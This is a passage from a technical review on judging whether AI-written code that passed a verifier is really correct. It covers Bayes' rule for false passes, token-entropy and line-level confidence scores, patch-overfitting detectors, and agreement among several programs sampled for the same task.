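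Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, applied the idea to systems like the one that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two channels that can each shut down the reactor. The main channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to believe it has no faults, so its builders had to show that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is so simple that it could plausibly be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby proved that the chance of both failing is at most the main channel's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the backup is imperfect. In their example these are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which gives 10⁻⁵. They add another 10⁻⁵ for causes common to both channels, such as a mistaken safety requirement, for a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

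The argument's weak point is the source of its numbers. Rushby relies on expert judgement and ranks the ways a verified program can still be wrong. The most likely is that someone formalised the requirements incorrectly, followed by gaps between what the proof covers and what the computer runs. A faulty prover is third and much less likely. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for simple, heavily scrutinised software, but acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such numbers. The failure rates of VCG's proved programs are more than ten times the top of that range. The comparison is loose, because perfection in Littlewood and Rushby's sense concerns only critical failures, but it is a reason not to apply the confidence placed in reactor software to specifications that a language model wrote.

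Two of the idea's proponents, Bloomfield and Rushby, have since concluded that reliable absolute probabilities often can't be obtained in practice, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). One alternative is to use the track record of similar systems, as *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes. AI-written code suits that approach because there is a lot of it and many of its errors surface quickly.

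### Bayes' rule for a pass

The second premise follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be the share of programs that are correct before verification, *s* the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong programs that it accepts (the false positive rate). Then

P(correct | pass) = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

The top line counts correct programs that pass, and the bottom line counts all programs that pass.

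The verifier in the earlier example has *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.40. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 programs right on an easy task, the verifier accepts about 903 correct programs and 20 wrong ones, so 2% of the passes are wrong. If the model gets only 200 of 1,000 right on a hard task, the verifier accepts 190 correct programs and 320 wrong ones, so 63% of the passes are wrong, even though the verdict is the same as on the easy task.

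*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states the rule in terms of odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by *s*/*f*, here about 2.4. Odds of 19 to 1 on the easy task become about 45 to 1, and odds of 1 to 4 on the hard task become about 3 to 5. Because both are multiplied by the same factor, the easy task still has higher odds after a pass. This difference disappears only if *f* is zero, and if *s* equals *f*, a pass carries no information.

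The OpenROAD verifier seems to have come close to that. Jayasuriya and colleagues report that 82.5% of the final scripts ran successfully on 120 single-step tasks. They give the verifier's precision as 0.849 and its recall, the share of working scripts it accepted, as 0.909. These figures fit 99 scripts that ran, of which the verifier accepted 90, and 21 that failed, of which it accepted 16. If so, *s* was 91% and *f* was 76%, and a pass raised the chance that a script would run from 82.5% to only 84.9%. A likely explanation is that the model had already been rewriting each script in response to the verifier's feedback, so the faults that remained were mostly ones the verifier couldn't detect.

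The evidence suggests that *s* and *f* don't vary between tasks in a way that cancels the differences in π. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models judged answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The models accepted correct answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones, but how often they rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. A lower *s* on hard problems makes a pass on them even less trustworthy.

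Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' errors were harder to catch. Suppose a better model raises π from 0.7 to 0.9, but its subtler mistakes raise *f* from 0.4 to 0.7. The share of passes that are wrong falls from 15% to about 8%. If *f* had stayed the same, it would have fallen to about 4%. A pass from the better model is still more likely to be correct, but the improvement is smaller than the model's accuracy suggests.

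Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same overall trend for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task with each of several models, used the original tests as the verifier, and rechecked the passing programs with a much larger test suite. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect, so the chance of a false pass depends on the task's tests as well as the model.

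### Shared blind spots

The third premise requires false passes to show detectable signs before anyone uses the program. Stroebl and colleagues found such signs when they asked models to follow conventions on naming, comments and line length. False passes followed these conventions less well than correct programs did, for every model and every measure they used. However, this is a difference between averages, and it may be far too small to identify individual false passes.

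A more serious objection is that a score computed from what the verifier has already examined may miss the same errors. Part of the OpenROAD score counts methods that are missing from a list of valid ones, and the verifier's third layer already compares method calls with the documentation. If the list and the documentation both wrongly include a method, a script that uses it passes and also gets a low uncertainty score. Multiplying odds, as Aksu does, is valid for several checks only if their errors are independent given whether the program is correct, so a second check that repeats the first adds no evidence.

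Even when programs are developed separately, their failures may not be independent. Littlewood and Rushby point to experiments in which programs written by different teams failed together more often than expected by chance. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too. The same could happen when one language model writes a program and another reviews it.

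The worry limits the third premise but does not refute it, because a verdict of accept or reject omits much of what happened during verification. Two OpenROAD scripts can both receive a clean pass even if the verifier recognised all 20 method calls in one and only 5 of 20 in the other. Their repair histories may differ just as much. These differences can help distinguish safer scripts from riskier ones without inspecting the code again. Evidence from outside the verifier, such as whether other programs written for the same request behave alike, can also help.

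Some errors will still leave no sign. A script that resizes the wrong cell but uses only documented methods and passes on the first attempt would do very well on all three parts of the OpenROAD score. The third premise is therefore only partly true, and how far it holds depends on the signals and on the kinds of error that get past the verifier.

### Running the program in a sandbox

An experiment by Stroebl and colleagues illustrates the fourth premise. They assigned a reward of 1 to a correct program, a penalty of between 0 and 8 to a false pass, and 0 if no program passed, then varied how many attempts a model could make. When false passes were penalized, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even though they did not penalize extra attempts. For weak models and high penalties, the best number was zero, so it was better not to use the model. In the example above, with a reward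 of 1 and a penalty of 2, running a program that passed gains an average of 0.93 on the easy task and loses an average of 0.88 on the hard one.

But besides running the program for real or discarding it, one can try it in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment where mistakes do no harm. If a trial takes few resources, it makes sense to run one whatever the score, and the fourth premise fails.

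This objection is strong against the running example. Jayasuriya and colleagues count a script as a success if it runs without an error, and one trial run is enough to check that. Their method took 34.8 seconds per single-step task, compared with 53.0 seconds for the method that repairs scripts by running them. Saving 18 seconds is little reason to rely on a prediction when a trial run would give the actual result.

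The case for the score is stronger when runs are slow or change something that other work depends on. In OpenROAD's multi-step tasks, each script alters the chip design that the next one receives, so an early error can spoil later steps that are correct in themselves. Repairing scripts by running them also took up to 6.8 runs per task. Saving a copy of the design before every step would help, but restoring a large environment has its own problems. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports that restoring virtual machines from snapshots is slow and takes a lot of storage, and that replaying an agent's actions can go wrong because the same actions don't always have the same effects. Some actions, such as sending a payment, can't realistically be rehearsed or undone.

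A sandbox also shows only what a program did, and someone still has to decide whether it was right. The LAMMPS simulation at the wrong temperature would run there without errors. A trial run is another verifier that can pass incorrect programs, so when trials take few resources, it makes sense to run them first and score only the programs that pass.

### A score or a stricter verifier

One objection to scoring is that a signal that predicts errors could instead be made a rule, rejecting every program that shows it. Vempaty and colleagues did this while developing VCG, after finding that about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted had no postcondition referring to the separate specification. Their check takes less than ten milliseconds and sends such components back for repair. A rule is better than a score when the signal is nearly always right and the fault is easy to repair.

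Most signals are less reliable. Even the VCG rule rejects some programs whose postconditions are meaningful but don't name anything in the specification. In the earlier example, 133 of the 157 accepted programs are correct and 24 are wrong. If a warning appears on 12 of the wrong programs and 20 of the correct ones, a hard rule that rejects every program with a warning would cut the false discovery rate from 15.3% to 9.6%, but it would also discard 20 correct programs. The rule is worthwhile only if the harm from accepting a wrong program is more than about 1.7 times the benefit of accepting a correct one.

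There is a stronger version of the point that proponents of scores have to concede. Let *V* be the verifier, *u* the uncertainty score and *t* a fixed threshold, and run a program *x* only if

*V*(*x*) = accept and *u*(*x*) ≤ *t*

This rule takes a program and returns yes or no, so it is a verifier. It accepts nothing that *V* rejects, so it is at least as strict as *V*. Once the threshold is fixed, how far a grade falls above or below it doesn't affect the outcome.

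Jayasuriya and colleagues report that filtering by uncertainty raised precision on OpenROAD from 80.0% to 93.3%, but they give figures for only one setting of the filter. A verifier with one more yes-or-no check could have produced the same improvement, so although the results may show that the signals are useful, they don't show that grading a pass is useful.

Grading a pass is useful when the acceptable chance of error varies. An engineer might accept a 20% chance of error in a script run on a scratch copy of a chip design, but only 1% when running the same script on the version that goes to the factory. One score can serve both decisions, whereas a verifier would need a separate version for each.

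Grading a pass also helps when reviewers have limited time. Someone who can check only 20 of the 157 accepted programs would find about three wrong ones by choosing at random, but seven or eight by choosing from the 32 that carry the warning. A finer ranking might help them find more. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) similarly found that finer-grained scores led to better choices when a language model had to pick the best of several attempts at a long task.

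The remaining use of a score is to combine evidence that is too weak to act on alone. The odds that a given program among the 157 is wrong are 24 to 133. If each of three warnings doubles those odds, a single warning raises the chance of error from 15% to 27%, which might not justify rejecting the program. All three together raise it to 59%, provided that the warnings are independent among correct programs and among incorrect ones. "Reject if all three appear" is again a yes-or-no rule, but showing that it is a good one requires first estimating how much each warning raises the odds. Warnings that share a cause, such as an unusual method that confuses the model and is missing from the documentation, raise the odds less together than this multiplication suggests.

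## Warning signs in the program text and the model's token probabilities

The easiest evidence to collect about a program that has passed a verifier is in its text and the model's token probabilities, because checking them doesn't require running the program or generating a second one for comparison. One warning sign is a call to a method that appears in no documentation. Another is a point in the program where the model gave a different piece of code almost the same probability as the one it wrote.

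### The OpenROAD code-level score

Jayasuriya and colleagues designed the code-level part of their score to catch scripts that pass the verifier but call methods that OpenROAD doesn't support. It compares names in the final script with lists of valid names, using three quantities:

- *h*ₘ is the share of the distinct methods called in the script that are missing from the list of known methods.
- *h*ᵢ is the number of imports that match no known method or type.
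- *h*ₑ is the number of unknown enumeration values. An enumeration is a fixed set of named options, such as the orientations a cell can have.

A weighted sum of the three gives a confidence score:

*c* = clip(1 − *λ*ᵢ*h*ᵢ − *λ*ₑ*h*ₑ − *λ*ₘ*h*ₘ, 0, 1)

The *λ*s are weights, and "clip" sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The code-level uncertainty is 1 − *c*.

If a script calls ten distinct methods, one of them unknown, and has no bad imports or enumeration values, then *h*ₘ is 1/10. With a weight of 1, the confidence is 0.9 and the uncertainty is 0.1.

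The formula combines a ratio with two counts, so a bad import adds the same amount to the uncertainty of any script, but an unknown method adds less when the script calls many other methods. In a script with 50 distinct methods, a single unknown method would give an uncertainty of only 0.02, even though one invented method is enough to stop the script.

Jayasuriya and colleagues don't report the weights, so nobody can recompute the score from their description. They also give filtering results only for the whole uncertainty score, so readers can't tell how much the code-level part contributes.

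### Why an unknown method is not an automatic failure

Python raises an exception when it reaches a call to a method that doesn't exist. If the list of known methods were complete, every script that calls an unlisted method should therefore go back for repair rather than pass with a slightly higher uncertainty score.

Grading makes sense if the list has gaps. A new release of OpenROAD may add methods that an older list lacks, and the list also has to cover ordinary Python methods such as `append`. Suppose the scripts that pass contain 1,000 method calls, 990 real and 10 invented, and the list is missing 2% of the real ones. Checking against it will flag about 20 real calls and the 10 invented ones. A flagged call then has about a one in three chance of being invented, so a flag is a good reason for caution, but a strict rule would be wasteful. An invented call may also be harmless if it is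 in a branch of the script that never runs.

The one-in-three chance that a flagged call is invented doesn't depend on how many other methods the script calls, so the ratio in the OpenROAD formula is hard to justify. A more natural score would estimate the chance that at least one call is invented. With two flagged calls, assuming their errors are independent, that chance is 1 − (2/3)², or 56%.

The list also contains only names, so a script that calls a real method on the wrong kind of object gets a code-level uncertainty of 0. The verifier's third layer, which the script has already passed, does check for this mistake, so the score is a weaker check in this respect.

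### Token entropy

A language model writes a program as a series of tokens, which are words, symbols or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program gets one of them. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is 0. With natural logarithms, a token at 99% and an alternative at 1% give an entropy of 0.06, and two tokens at 50% each give 0.69.

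The simplest score for a whole program is the average entropy of its tokens. But most tokens in a program are nearly forced by the grammar or by what came before, and a mistake may depend on a single choice between `<` and `<=`, which averaging hides. Suppose one 200-token program has 195 tokens with an entropy of 0.02 and five with an entropy of 0.9, while another has an entropy of 0.05 at every token. The averages are 0.042 and 0.05, so the program with five highly uncertain tokens looks safer. Averaging only the five highest values in each program gives 0.9 and 0.05, which reverses the order.

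*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) tested this five-token average on four sets of Python problems. Besides HumanEval, these were MBPP, another set of short problems, and two sets of competition problems from APPS, at introductory and interview level. Five open-weight models each wrote one program per problem, and a program counted as correct if it passed the problem's official tests. The table gives the AUROC for each model and set, with the result for the ordinary average over all tokens in the last column:

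| Model | APPS introductory | APPS interview | HumanEval | MBPP | Mean of the four | Mean using all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.813 | 0.798 | 0.729 | 0.570 | 0.728 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.807 | 0.756 | 0.591 | 0.599 | 0.688 | 0.623 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.701 | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.614 | 0.673 | 0.547 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.573 | 0.616 | 0.613 | 0.592 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0.637 | 0.634 | 0.466 | 0.616 | 0.588 | 0.483 |

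The five-token average beat the ordinary average for every model, by 0.07 to 0.13. Using only the most uncertain token was less reliable. For Qwen3-14B it gave a mean AUROC of 0.632, worse than averaging all the tokens, presumably because one high value often has nothing to do with an error. Results improved as the number of tokens rose from one to five and then levelled off. The five-token average also beat the ordinary average when Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote C++, Java, Go and JavaScript, with AUROCs between 0.625 and 0.690.

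However, the results vary so much between models that the best figures are a poor guide to how well the score will work for a new model. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family, yet on the introductory APPS problems the score worked well for one (0.813) and barely worked for the other (0.573). On HumanEval, the score did slightly worse than guessing for DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

*Code Is More Than Text* also computed the score separately for code and comments. For Qwen3-14B, the five most uncertain code tokens gave an AUROC of 0.716, and the five most uncertain comment tokens gave 0.375. A value below 0.5 means the ranking is backwards, so programs with more uncertain comments were more often correct. A comment can be worded in many ways without changing what the program does, which would explain an AUROC near 0.5 but not one well below it. Using both code and comments gave 0.728, but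 a gain of 0.012 over code alone, for one model, is too small to settle whether comments should be kept.

### Confident and wrong

In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) got less encouraging results with smaller models. They computed 17 uncertainty scores for four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with more thorough tests. The best score for each combination of model and problem set had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, and no single score was best in every combination. These values are close to those for HumanEval and MBPP in the table, so the values near 0.8 may be due as much to the APPS problems as to the five-token average.

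On BigCodeBench, whose tasks rely heavily on code libraries, two of the four models were more confident in wrong programs than in correct ones. Rathnasuriya and Yang measured confidence by averaging the probabilities that the model gave to the least confident tenth of the tokens in each program. For CodeLlama, the average was 0.73 in wrong programs and 0.60 in correct ones. Of the tenth of CodeLlama's programs with the highest average confidence, none was correct, compared with 6.5% of all its programs.

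Some of the signal may also come from the problem rather than the program. In these experiments each problem usually contributes one program, so AUROC mostly compares programs written for different problems. A score that identified hard problems would therefore do better than 0.5 even if it couldn't tell a correct program from a wrong one for the same problem. Rathnasuriya and Yang computed six scores from the prompt alone. For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, the best of these reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.67 for the best score computed from the finished program. In most other settings the prompt scores were weaker, between 0.52 and 0.62. Identifying hard problems still helps someone decide which programs to run, but it doesn't help them choose between two programs for the same task.

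Training can also change what a given level of confidence means. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared OpenCoder before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The model's average confidence in its wrong programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, while AUROC stayed close to 0.5. A threshold chosen for one version of a model may therefore let through far more wrong programs from the next version.

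The OpenROAD score doesn't use token probabilities, which could be misleading for repaired scripts. When a model rewrites a script after a failed check, it copies most of the lines from the version in its prompt. Copied tokens are likely to have low entropy whether or not they are right, so a script that has been repaired several times could look more certain than it should. Each line's entropy when it was first written might be more informative. Token probabilities are also unavailable for some commercial models.

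### Confidence line by line

A reviewer who sees a low score for a whole program still doesn't know where to look. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) tried to estimate the chance that each line of a program needs to change.

Gros and Devanbu needed programs with the wrong lines marked. GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote programs for 1,775 problems, including some taken from GitHub projects. When a program failed its tests, two stronger models tried to repair it with as few changes as possible, and the researchers kept the smallest repair that passed. They marked the lines it changed as wrong and the rest as correct. In one example, GPT-4o's program to rotate the digits of a number was correct except for one `>=`.

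If neither model could repair a program, the researchers compared it with a known solution, or discarded it if there was none. They discarded 407 of GPT-4o's 953 failed programs this way, nearly all of them attempts at contest problems. The data therefore underrepresent programs that need more than a small repair.

Gros and Devanbu compared several ways of estimating the chance that a line of code is correct. The method that needs the least computation uses the lowest token probability in the line. Another prompts the model to state its confidence in each line, and a third checks how much of the line reappears in other programs sampled for the same problem. The last uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations as it processes the code. That language model need not be the one that wrote the program.

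They judged the estimates mainly by the Brier skill score, which measures the improvement over giving every line the same probability, namely the overall share of correct lines. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than that constant scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. They also tried Platt scaling, which uses labelled examples to fit a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. These are the results for lines written by GPT-4o:

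| Source of the estimate | Skill before scaling | Skill after scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Agreement with other samples | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Confidence stated by the model | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Probe on a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

Raw token probabilities were badly calibrated. Scaling lowered their expected calibration error from 0.29 to 0.01, but it did so by moving nearly every estimate to the overall average. The scaled estimates carried little information, with a skill of 0.03. Rathnasuriya and Yang found the same for whole programs. Scaling cut the Brier score of CodeLlama's average confidence on MBPP+ from 0.459 to 0.248, but the skill was about 0.001.

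The probes did better, but they depended heavily on having similar code in their training data. When Gros and Devanbu trained them on three problem sets and tested them on the fourth, their skill on GPT-4o's code was at most 0.08, even after scaling on the new set. Part of the drop probably comes from testing on a single set. When all the sets are pooled, a probe gains skill just by identifying which set a line comes from, because some sets have far more wrong lines than others. A probe for OpenROAD scripts would almost certainly need labelled OpenROAD scripts for training.

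*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) supports working at a smaller scale than the whole program. In tests with 14 models on program repair, vulnerability repair and code refinement, fine-grained confidence scores had lower calibration error than a single score for the whole output. This makes sense for repairs, because the model copies most of the code and the few tokens it edits decide whether the result is right.

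### After the verifier has removed the easy failures

All of these experiments included programs that a verifier would have rejected, and the errors that are easiest to detect with an uncertainty score are often the ones a verifier rejects most easily.

In the earlier example of 200 programs, 60 are wrong, and the verifier rejects 36 of them and accepts 24. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.90 when it compares correct programs with the 36 rejected ones, but only 0.55 when it compares them with the 24 false passes. Leaving aside the few correct programs that the verifier rejects, the AUROC over everything the model wrote is the weighted average:

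0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.76

After the verifier has done its work, the same score has an AUROC of 0.55.

The score could instead do better on passed programs than on all programs, if the verifier happened to remove the errors that the score misses. In this example, an overall AUROC of 0.76 is compatible with any value from 0.40 to 1 on the passed programs, so readers can infer very little from it about how well the score works on them.

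How much the published figures mislead depends on the verifier. If it only checks syntax, and the model rarely makes syntax errors, nearly all wrong programs pass and the two AUROCs will be close. They could be far apart if the verifier is a thorough test suite, or for the OpenROAD code-level score, which counts a kind of error the verifier has already checked for.

### Patches that have passed their tests

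The best evidence on code that has passed a verifier comes from research on automated program repair. *Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) measured the average entropy of patches for Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. When Codex, an early OpenAI model, rewrote single lines, the average entropy was 0.19 for correct patches, 0.28 for patches that passed the tests and 0.57 for patches that failed them. The gap from correct patches was therefore 0.38 for failing patches but only 0.09 for passing ones. If the passing group includes the correct patches, the gap between correct patches and wrong patches that passed would be somewhat larger than 0.09.

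The other models and repair methods showed a similar pattern. In all 16 combinations tested on these bugs, failing patches had higher average entropy than passing ones. In two combinations, correct patches and passing patches had the same average entropy to two decimal places.

In *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*, Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024) obtained a stronger result by comparing each patch with the code it replaced. They used a language model to compute the entropy of both versions, then subtracted the patch's entropy from the original code's. A positive difference means the patch is more predictable, or "natural", than the buggy code. For a bug in a charting library, the correct patch added a missing check and scored 0.25, while a wrong patch that passed all the tests scored −1.18.

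Yang and colleagues tested the measure on 1,290 test-passing patches for 197 bugs, with exactly one correct patch per bug. It ranked the correct patch first for 127 of the bugs, compared with 85 for the best earlier tool. On another set of 2,147 passing patches, they classified a patch as correct if its difference was positive. This rule kept 76% of the correct patches and rejected 62% of the wrong ones, and 90% of the patches it kept were correct.

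The precision is high largely because most of the patches were already correct. Those three figures are consistent only if about 82% of the patches were correct before filtering, so the filter raised precision from 82% to 90%. Labeling every patch correct would have been right more often (82%) than the filter was (73.5%). If only 16% of the patches had been correct, a filter that kept the same share of correct patches and the same share of incorrect ones would have had a precision of about 27%.

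*Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on passing patches, with correct and incorrect ones in the proportions that repair tools actually produce. Ten older tools wrote 819 of the patches, of which 129 (about 16%) were correct. RepairLLaMA, a tool built on a language model, wrote another 170, of which 63 were correct. One of the detectors was based on naturalness and is probably the method of Yang and colleagues.

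The naturalness detector did little better than guessing. It kept 54% of the older tools' correct patches and rejected 49% of their wrong ones. It kept 79% of RepairLLaMA's correct patches but rejected only 23% of its wrong ones. For a yes-or-no label, AUROC is the average of these two shares. It was therefore about 0.51 on both sets, compared with 0.69 in the test by Yang and colleagues. Williams and colleagues suggest that patches written by language models look natural whether or not they are correct. If so, naturalness will be a poor warning sign for most AI-written code.

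The best detector used a language model to classify patches. Its AUROC, calculated the same way, was 0.66 on the older tools' patches and 0.57 on RepairLLaMA's, where it was not clearly better than chance. Williams and colleagues also counted how many patches a developer would have to inspect before finding a correct one. Picking patches at random did better than the detectors in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the detector. There were only about nine patches per bug from the older tools and three from RepairLLaMA, so a detector could spare a developer few inspections and could easily discard the only correct patch.

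Other detectors have also done worse on unfamiliar patches. Wu and colleagues describe a retest of nine of them on the 1,988 PraPR patches mentioned earlier, in which both similarity rules and trained classifiers lost accuracy.

These studies used older models and mostly Java bugs, and none tested the five-token average on programs that had passed a verifier. That experiment would be easy to run but would need a lot of data, because false passes are scarce. With the 24 false passes and 133 correct programs in the earlier example, a measured AUROC of 0.60 would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.13, so the score might be no better than guessing. The OpenROAD verifier's figures imply only about 16 false passes among the single-step scripts. Narrowing the margin to about ±0.06 would take roughly 100 false passes and 550 correct programs, all from the same model and the same kind of task.

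## Disagreement among several programs written for the same task

Other programs written for the same task give further evidence about whether a passed program is correct. On a task with one right answer, correct programs all give the same outputs, however they are written. Mistakes take many forms, so wrong programs are less likely to agree. If ten attempts at a task mostly give the same outputs, those outputs are probably right, but if the outputs vary widely, the model probably had no reliable way to solve the task.

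### Grouping programs by behaviour

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Send the model the same request several times, with enough randomness that the programs differ.
2. Generate some inputs. Nobody needs to know the correct outputs.
3. Run every program on every input and record what comes out.
4. Put programs with identical outputs in the same group.
5. Compute a score from the sizes of the groups.

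Suppose ten programs fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The largest group has a share of 60%. Entropy, applied to groups here rather than to tokens, is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten programs agreed and 2.30 if no two did. Groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have the same largest share as groups of 6, 3 and 1 but a higher entropy, 1.23. They don't clearly deserve more doubt, because four programs that each disagree with all the others may contain four unrelated mistakes, whereas three that agree with each other suggest a second interpretation of the request.

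Both numbers describe the task, so a passed program from the group of three gets the same score as one from the group of six. For deciding whether to run a particular program, the number of the other nine that agree with it is more useful. That number is five for a program in the group of six, two for one in the group of three and zero for the remaining program.

Treating disagreement between programs as a sign of uncertainty assumes that each input has one correct output. If a task accepts any shortest route between two points, two correct programs can return different routes.

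### Deciding whether two programs behave alike

No general method can determine whether two programs always behave alike, so researchers use approximations. The most direct is to run both on the same inputs and compare the outputs. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri, 2025) groups programs whose outputs match, which it calls functional clustering. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku each wrote 50 programs for every LiveCodeBench problem, and GPT-4o wrote the inputs. The system returned a program from the largest group if that group's share reached a threshold, and otherwise gave no answer.

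On average, about 65% of the programs were wrong. Ravuri reports an error rate of 2% at a threshold of 0.34, with 63.2% of the problems left unanswered. At a threshold of 0.57 there were no errors, but 84.4% of the problems went unanswered. These figures exclude seven problems that accept more than one output.

The 2% appears to be a share of all problems, not of the returned answers. Ravuri also gives a 1% setting, which solved 54 of the 212 problems, compared with 33 for the zero-error setting. If the 1% were a share of the returned answers, one mistake among 55 would exceed it, and the two settings would have given the same result. Two per cent of 212 problems is four wrong answers alongside 78 correct ones, so about 5% of the returned answers were wrong, which is still far better than 65%. Ravuri tuned the thresholds on the same problems, so results may be worse on new ones.

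Ravuri also proves that a group's measured share quickly approaches its true share as the number of programs grows. If a model produces some behaviour 30% of the time, the chance that at least half of 100 programs show it is less than 1 in 6,000. The proof doesn't establish whether a common behaviour is correct.

Two different programs can also look the same if they give the same output on every input tried. If they differ on 5% of inputs, 20 random inputs will show no difference 36% of the time. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used up to 20 inputs but made about half of them boundary values, such as zero and the empty list, where small differences often show up.

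Code-MUE takes partial agreement into account. It builds a table of the share of inputs on which each pair of programs agrees, then computes the table's von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics. If every pair agrees on all inputs or on none, this equals the ordinary entropy of the groups, which is 0.90 in the example. Code-MUE then divides by the maximum, 2.30. If the group of three matched the group of six on 19 of 20 inputs, and the remaining program matched neither, the entropy before division would drop to 0.42. That drop could be a drawback for code that has passed a verifier, because an incorrect program that passes may fail only in an edge case.

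Ren and colleagues sampled 100 programs per task from each of eight models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The score's AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 on HumanEval, 0.79 to 0.90 on MBPP, 0.66 to 0.91 on translation between programming languages, and 0.54 to 0.82 on QuixBugs, a set of 40 small repair tasks. They counted a task as solved if any of the 100 programs passed its tests, so these values measure how well the score identifies tasks the model can solve in 100 attempts, not how well it identifies correct programs. They set no threshold, so no fixed share of tasks went unanswered. On HumanEval, the error rate among the remaining tasks fell steeply as they rejected the most uncertain 10% to 20% of tasks.

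Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of particular values and works out the conditions and result for each path, so in principle it can cover every input. A solver can then search for an input on which two programs differ. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, used this method to compare five programs per LiveCodeBench problem, generated by two older models, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and codegen-6B-mono. They counted a pair as equivalent if ten seconds of searching found no difference, so programs that differ but are hard to analyse could be counted as equivalent. Their entropy formula also omits the probability that normally multiplies each logarithm. Ten programs split into groups of 6, 3 and 1 would score 4.02, and the group of one would contribute more than half of that.

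The best version of the score had a correlation of about −0.5 with the share of tests passed for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and a weaker correlation of −0.24 for codegen-6B-mono. Sharma and David then removed some of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's wrong answers from a sample and tested a rule that withheld the most uncertain of the remaining answers. They counted an answer as correct if it passed 90% of its tests. The rule wrongly withheld 17.5% of the answers and wrongly accepted 0.01%. The second figure is probably the fraction 0.01, or 1%, because one mistake among the benchmark's 831 problems would be 0.12%. If half the answers in the sample were correct, the rule left about two-thirds of the problems unanswered.

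When running the programs is impractical, a language model can judge whether they are equivalent. *Functional Entropy* tested this with five models from OpenAI and Google, each of which wrote one program to be scored and ten more for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether pairs of programs would give the same outputs. AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.87 on LiveCodeBench's Python problems, from 0.62 to 0.70 on Java, and from 0.66 to 0.84 on SQL database queries. The experiment ranked programs without a cut-off, so again no tasks went unanswered. The judge seldom grouped programs that behaved differently, but it often separated programs that behaved alike, for up to 45% of SQL responses by the highest estimate. Wrongly separating programs makes the model that wrote them look less certain than it is.

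*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared several grouping methods on LiveCodeBench but did not test a judge of this kind. Grouping programs by running them on generated inputs tracked correctness best for all four models shown. Symbolic execution did much worse, partly because it explored impossible inputs such as arrays of negative length. It also often ran out of time on complex programs and had to treat them as equivalent.

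### What a disagreement proves

If two programs give different outputs for the same input, and only one output can be correct, then at least one program is wrong. Such a disagreement proves there is an error, while most other warning signs only indicate that one is more likely. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) used such disagreements in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* to put a lower bound on a model's error rate without a reference answer.

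Let *E* be the chance that a program from the model gives a wrong output on a typical input. Let *I*, the incoherence, be the chance that two independently written programs give different outputs on it. Two correct outputs are always the same, so whenever the programs disagree, the first is wrong or the second is. The chance of that is at most *E* + *E*, which gives

*I* ≤ 2*E*, or *E* ≥ *I*/2

The same argument works for whole programs. Two programs drawn at random with replacement from groups of 6, 3 and 1 come from different groups with probability 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54, so at least 27% of the programs are wrong. Counting gives a stronger result here. Only one group can be right, and the largest has six programs, so at least four of the ten are wrong. Neither method gives an upper limit, since all ten could be wrong.

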